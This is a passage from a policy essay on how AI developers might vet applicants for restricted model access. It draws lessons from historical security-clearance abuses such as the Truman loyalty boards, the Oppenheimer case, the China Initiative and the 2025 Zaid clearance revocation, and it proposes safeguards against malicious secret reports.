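The developer should track each source's reports, recording whether staff confirmed, disproved or couldn't resolve them. It should also record whether each confirmed report met a ground for refusal, since a true report can concern a harmless person. The unresolved reports matter most because they are often the largest group. If another company has sent 20 warnings, of which staff confirmed 5, disproved 5 and never resolved 10, its accuracy could be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. Staff will trust the company too much if they treat the unresolved warnings as true, but ignoring them means learning only about the warnings that were easy to check. Staff would do better to pick a few unresolved reports at random and investigate them thoroughly.

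Even with all these methods, the developer still doesn't know how the people it refuses would have behaved. It can partly find out by admitting some borderline applicants to a closely monitored tier whose tools can do little more than the public models. It should choose these applicants by lottery, because staff would favour the ones they already trust.

The developer needs few people for this trial, since dangerous people should be much more common in this group. On the earlier figures, about 13 in 10,000 applicants would have a report against them and fail to clear themselves, and 2.7 of those 13 would be dangerous. If all 13 joined the trial and the dangerous ones misused the model as they would have elsewhere, staff who catch half of all misusers should catch one or two. That is at least as many as they would expect to catch among 2,000 unscreened ordinary members. If several such groups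 produced no misuse, the developer would have good reason to think it was giving adverse reports too much weight.

An attacker might behave well during the trial to get into a higher tier, so a clean trial record shouldn't count for much in an application for one. The method is also unsuitable for any model that could do great harm in a single use. For those models, the developer has to rely mainly on planted applications and second decisions, and it will never know how many of the people it refused were harmless.

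## Preventing abuse of secret reports

One phone call to Agent Kelley could have revealed his mistake about Rahinah Ibrahim. Review works less well when someone in the system wants the wrong result, or when nobody knows who made the accusation. American vetting has failed for both reasons since the 1940s. Defenders of the vetting often had a serious argument, and AI developers are likely to hear similar ones from their own security staff.

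### Informants the board could not name

In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. A board could have an employee dismissed if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe he was disloyal. Truman promised that the citizens on the review board had "no ax to grind" (*Statement by the President on the Government's Employee Loyalty Program*, reprinted by Teaching American History).

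In July 1948 a regional board wrote to Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff for the government's employment service, that it had heard she was or had been a Communist. She denied it on oath, admitting only that she had briefly belonged to one listed organisation and had attended one Communist meeting in 1932, as a student in a seminar on party platforms. Four people, including her pastor, testified for her at the first hearing, and she brought affidavits from about 70 more to her appeal. Nobody testified against her, but the regional board and the appeal board both relied on confidential FBI reports and found reasonable grounds to think her disloyal. She lost her job.

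The informants had not spoken under oath, and one had inferred Bailey's membership from the company she kept. Her union had been through factional quarrels, so she asked whether any of the informants had been active in it. The review board's chairman replied that he hadn't "the slightest knowledge" of who they were. He knew only that the FBI vouched for five or six of them.

The government won on appeal by two votes to one. Prettyman (1950), in *Bailey v. Richardson*, reasoned that the President would otherwise have to choose between employing someone he reasonably suspected and exposing his informants and methods. He added that nobody has a right to a government job, and that Bailey had received written questions, a lawyer and two hearings. But he struck down the part of the order that barred her from federal employment for three years, because it punished her without a trial. The U.S. Supreme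 Court's *Bailey v. Richardson* (1951) affirmed the judgment in a single sentence because the justices had split evenly.

The argument supports hiding the informants' names from Bailey, but not from the board. If the board had been given the names, a member could have found out whether a union rival was among them. Judge Edgerton warned in dissent that a malicious or demented informer could now ruin any civil servant unless the agent who interviewed the informer noticed.

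More people resigned because of the programme than were dismissed. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* gives an early count, when the FBI had looked further into 6,344 employees. Boards had judged 59 of them disloyal, 883 had resigned rather than face a hearing, and 44 only shared a name with a suspect. By April 1951 the government had dismissed 308 people and another 3,103 had resigned under investigation, according to The Press' *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951). Some who resigned may have had something to hide, but others may not have wanted to fight accusations from people they couldn't identify.

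That same month Truman changed the test to "reasonable doubt" about an employee's loyalty, which in effect left employees to prove they were loyal, as *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)* explains. He had feared that the programme could become a witch hunt but defended it as necessary for security. Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* quotes an estimate of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations between 1947 and 1956, out of more than five million people screened. The low dismissal rate leaves out the resignations and the people who kept quiet to stay out of trouble.

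### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission had known about his Communist friends and relatives when it cleared him in 1947. He then advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended his clearance the next month, and its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

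The commission's lawyer could read the secret files, but Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and couldn't. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and passed on what he said to his lawyers. A three-man board found him loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance, by two votes to one. The commission's general manager then sent the commissioners a new analysis of the case, which Oppenheimer's side had no chance to answer. The commissioners voted four to one against him, a day before his consulting contract was due to run out.

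The decision's defenders can point out that Oppenheimer did lie to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and that he admitted at the hearing to inventing part of his account. The commission's majority wrote that he had been entitled to his opinion on the bomb, and relied on his character and associations instead. A finding about character and associations is hard to disprove. Staff who want to remove a critic can usually find a lie or a broken rule somewhere in a long career, so it is useful to ask whether they would have acted on it if the critic had agreed with them.

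Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died. She said that the process was flawed and had broken the commission's own regulations, and that evidence of its bias had grown over time.

### Suspicion by origin

The Justice Department started its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), writing in MIT Technology Review, found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, of whom nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though some of the others were still awaiting trial or were abroad. Prosecutors had charged economic espionage or theft of trade secrets in only 19 of the 77 cases, and many of the cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese funding or positions.

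Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was one of the academics. According to the Knoxville News Sentinel, an FBI agent admitted at Hu's trial in 2021 that he had used false information to put Hu on the No Fly List and had wrongly suggested to the university that Hu worked with the Chinese military. The university suspended Hu after his indictment and later dismissed him. After the jury failed to agree, a judge acquitted Hu and the university rehired him. The agent's private warning to the university is the part of the case most like a report to an AI developer.

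The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, ran parallel inquiries by writing to universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign ties. *Pall of suspicion* (Mervis, 2023), in Science magazine, counted 246 such scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. About four in five were Asian. NIH officials replied that many had concealed foreign grants or second jobs, and that the universities had made the employment decisions. But a university that depends on NIH money can't easily ignore a letter from NIH, and it can dismiss someone without the evidence a court would require.

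*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more willing to answer, so these shares may be too high for the whole group. Jia and colleagues studied publications and found that after the NIH inquiries began, American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those with other foreign partners.

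The Justice Department's China Initiative responded to a real threat. In 2021, for example, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative in February 2022, thought that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutors. He ended it because grouping cases under one country's name had encouraged the belief that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Such a standard is dangerous because informants and investigators who watch one group more closely will report more of its harmless members, which makes a report about any member weaker evidence.

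### The clearances revoked in 2025

Mark Zaid is a Washington lawyer who has held a security clearance for more than 20 years and often represents whistleblowers. One client's complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment in 2019. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and later suggested that someone should sue him, "maybe for treason". In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol.

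On 22 March Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and 14 others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) lists Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton among the 14. Trump's only stated reason was that their access was "no longer in the national interest". There was no secret report, or even an allegation that Zaid could have answered. His case is relevant because it tests what happens when a powerful official uses a vetting system against someone without a report.

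In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the order as it applied to Zaid. He accepted that courts can't second-guess an agency's assessment of whether someone is a security risk. But no agency had assessed Zaid, and the government conceded that it had given him none of the usual process. Ali found on the evidence so far that the only reason for the revocation was Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government. Zaid had unusually good evidence because officials had attacked him at a rally, on social media and in a press release. Someone who loses access to an AI capability after a private phone call would have no comparable evidence to show a judge.

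The Justice Department argues that the Constitution gives decisions about classified information to the executive, not to judges (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*, 2026). That position is reasonable when officials have studied a person and made a prediction about him. But *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026) reports that on 14 May 2026 the department's lawyer took it much further, telling the appeals court that judges couldn't review the President's clearance orders even if they targeted all Catholics or all Asians.

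The court heard Zaid's case with those of four law firms that Trump had also targeted. Lower courts had ruled for all four firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*. The appeal judges asked the government about its use of "national security" and "national interest", Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reports. The difference matters because almost anything can be in the national interest. In late July, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* still listed the case as ongoing.

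Zaid could lose his clearance again even if he ultimately wins the case. Ali left agencies free to revoke it for other reasons through the ordinary process, and the government kept that option open when it agreed to obey the injunction, Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reported.

### How this could happen in AI access

No one is publicly known to have lost a place in an AI access scheme because of a malicious secret report, but some of the conditions for this to happen already exist.

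**A competitor could use a secret report to harm a rival.** When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, it said that OpenAI had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI knew the reason and could answer in public, but someone accused in a secret report might not be able to. Suppose two testing firms are bidding for the same hospital contract, and one falsely tells the developer that the other's best tester sells exploits to criminals. If the developer suspends the tester and takes three weeks to clear him, but the hospital chooses its contractor in two, his firm could lose the contract even if nobody believed the report. This is another reason to suspend an existing member only when the alleged danger is serious and immediate.

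**A developer refuses its critics.** Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he posted images showing that the generator could reproduce scenes from films (Marcus and Southen, 2024, in IEEE Spectrum). That case involved no secret report or vetted tier, but the same thing could happen less visibly in an access scheme. Suppose the independent researcher embarrassed the developer last year by publishing a jailbreak for its model. Staff might then find his former colleague's report persuasive, though they would have discounted the same report about anyone else, and they might not notice the double standard.

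**One error can lead to exclusion everywhere.** A false warning sent through the Frontier Model Forum could reach five other companies. If all five refuse the applicant, their refusals can look like separate judgements. Similarly, one board's finding barred Bailey from every federal agency for three years.

**An official could present a personal preference as security advice.** The government has already used its power over access, in the June 2026 order on foreign nationals and in clearing the trusted partners. Nothing public shows that it used either to punish a critic or help a friend, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had. Developers also have reasons to keep officials happy. In September 2026 a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain on security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit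 Against DOD*. That dispute was about procurement, not vetting a user, but a company that has lost such a case might hesitate to reject an official's advice about a customer.

American law limits what officials may ask companies to do. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. If an official got a developer to refuse an applicant because of his opinions, the applicant could make the same kind of claim, but he would first have to find out about the request.

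### Protecting people who find flaws

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two protections for outsiders who test models in good faith: a *legal safe harbour*, in which the company promises not to sue them, and a *technical safe harbour*, in which it also promises not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Since any attacker would claim to be a researcher, the paper proposes having an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, or at least giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

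Developers have adopted the legal protection more readily than the technical one. By 2024 several large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had promised not to sue people who followed their rules when reporting security flaws, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid bounties for jailbreaks. Those programmes authorise testers the company has accepted, often on condition that they keep the details confidential, so they are least useful to people the company does not want to hear from.

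The law mostly does not protect people against losing access to AI capabilities because of a secret report. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime statute, but the policy doesn't require companies to restore a researcher's account. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious risks, but it doesn't cover customers or people applying for access.

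None of these measures clearly stops a developer from refusing a critic access to a cyber tier. The sample grounds for refusal exclude criticism of the developer, but they include deliberately evading its monitoring, which is roughly what researchers do when they test that monitoring. That ground needs the same exception for good-faith research as the ground on breaking into computers. If the developer proposes to refuse someone who has published flaws in its models, the case should also go automatically to a reviewer outside the company, who should ask whether the developer would have refused someone else on the same evidence. A criminal could publish a trivial flaw to qualify for this review, but the reviewer could still uphold the refusal.

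### Safeguards and their limits

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| A named source in the file | Accusations from people whose motives nobody can check | A named person who lies well |
| Penalties for knowingly false reports | Rivals inventing allegations | Honest mistakes, and liars with nothing to lose |
| Vetting staff who don't answer to sales or communications | Refusing critics and competitors | Pressure from the chief executive |
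| A rule against relying on another company's refusal | One error leading to exclusion everywhere | Several companies believing the same false report |
| A log of outside requests | Officials' wishes passing as security advice | Hints that nobody writes down |
| Published refusal statistics | Gradual or unequal tightening | Injustice to one person |
| Outside inspection | Abuse that staff hide or don't notice | Harm done before the inspector arrives |

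The developer can still accept anonymous tips, but should use them only as leads. Under this rule it will lose some true reports from people too frightened to give their names. Government agencies may also refuse to identify their sources, as the FBI did with Bailey's board. In that case the agency should name an official who has checked the source's identity and motive and will answer questions about both. If it won't, the developer should treat the warning as an anonymous tip.

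Penalties should apply only to people who knew that their report was false. Broader penalties would deter honest people who weren't certain. American courts applied the same limit in the case of Wilfred Rattigan, an FBI official who had complained of discrimination and said that colleagues retaliated by reporting him as a security risk. The appeals court in Washington ruled in 2012 that he could sue over the report if they knew it was false, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in Zaid's case. But Rattigan lost in 2015 because he couldn't show that anyone had lied, and developers would often have the same difficulty.

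If staff can prove one malicious lie in ten, a rival who profits from the other nine will be deterred only if the penalty is more than nine times the gain from each lie. Losing access for two years might deter a testing firm that depends on the model, but it wouldn't deter an informant who doesn't use the model.

A company can easily separate adjudicators from its other staff. Sales and communications staff should have no access to vetting files. If they know something relevant about an applicant, they should submit a report like anyone else, with their name and interest recorded. The company's lawyers can tell the adjudicator what the law requires but shouldn't mention that an applicant has been a nuisance. These rules don't stop adjudicators from caring about their employer's reputation, and any who own its shares also have a stake in its profits.

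The log should cover every attempt by someone outside the vetting team to influence a decision about a named applicant, including attempts by officials, investors and the company's own chief executive. Staff should record who contacted them, what the person asked for, which published ground the person cited and what the developer did. A request that matches no published ground should have no effect. The developer can publish yearly totals even when it must keep individual requests secret, unless the law also forbids publishing the totals. An official who knows about the log may only drop vague hints in informal conversation, and a nervous company may do what it thinks the official wants without being asked.

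The published statistics should give the number of applications, refusals under each ground, withdrawals after notice, refusals that relied on an outside report, and successful appeals. Counting only formal refusals would miss everyone who withdrew after receiving a letter about an allegation, and in the early years of the loyalty programme, people who resigned outnumbered those dismissed by about ten to one. A sudden rise in any of these figures would give journalists and inspectors a reason to ask questions. But one malicious refusal won't stand out if a developer refuses only a dozen people a year because of reports.

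An inspector can read each of those dozen files and speak to the informants, instead of relying on a sample. He should also be able to contact the applicants, see the log and publish his findings without the developer's approval. To keep him independent, the developer could pay him through an industry body for a fixed term that the developer can't cut short. Even then, he would mostly find abuses after a tester had already lost the contract.
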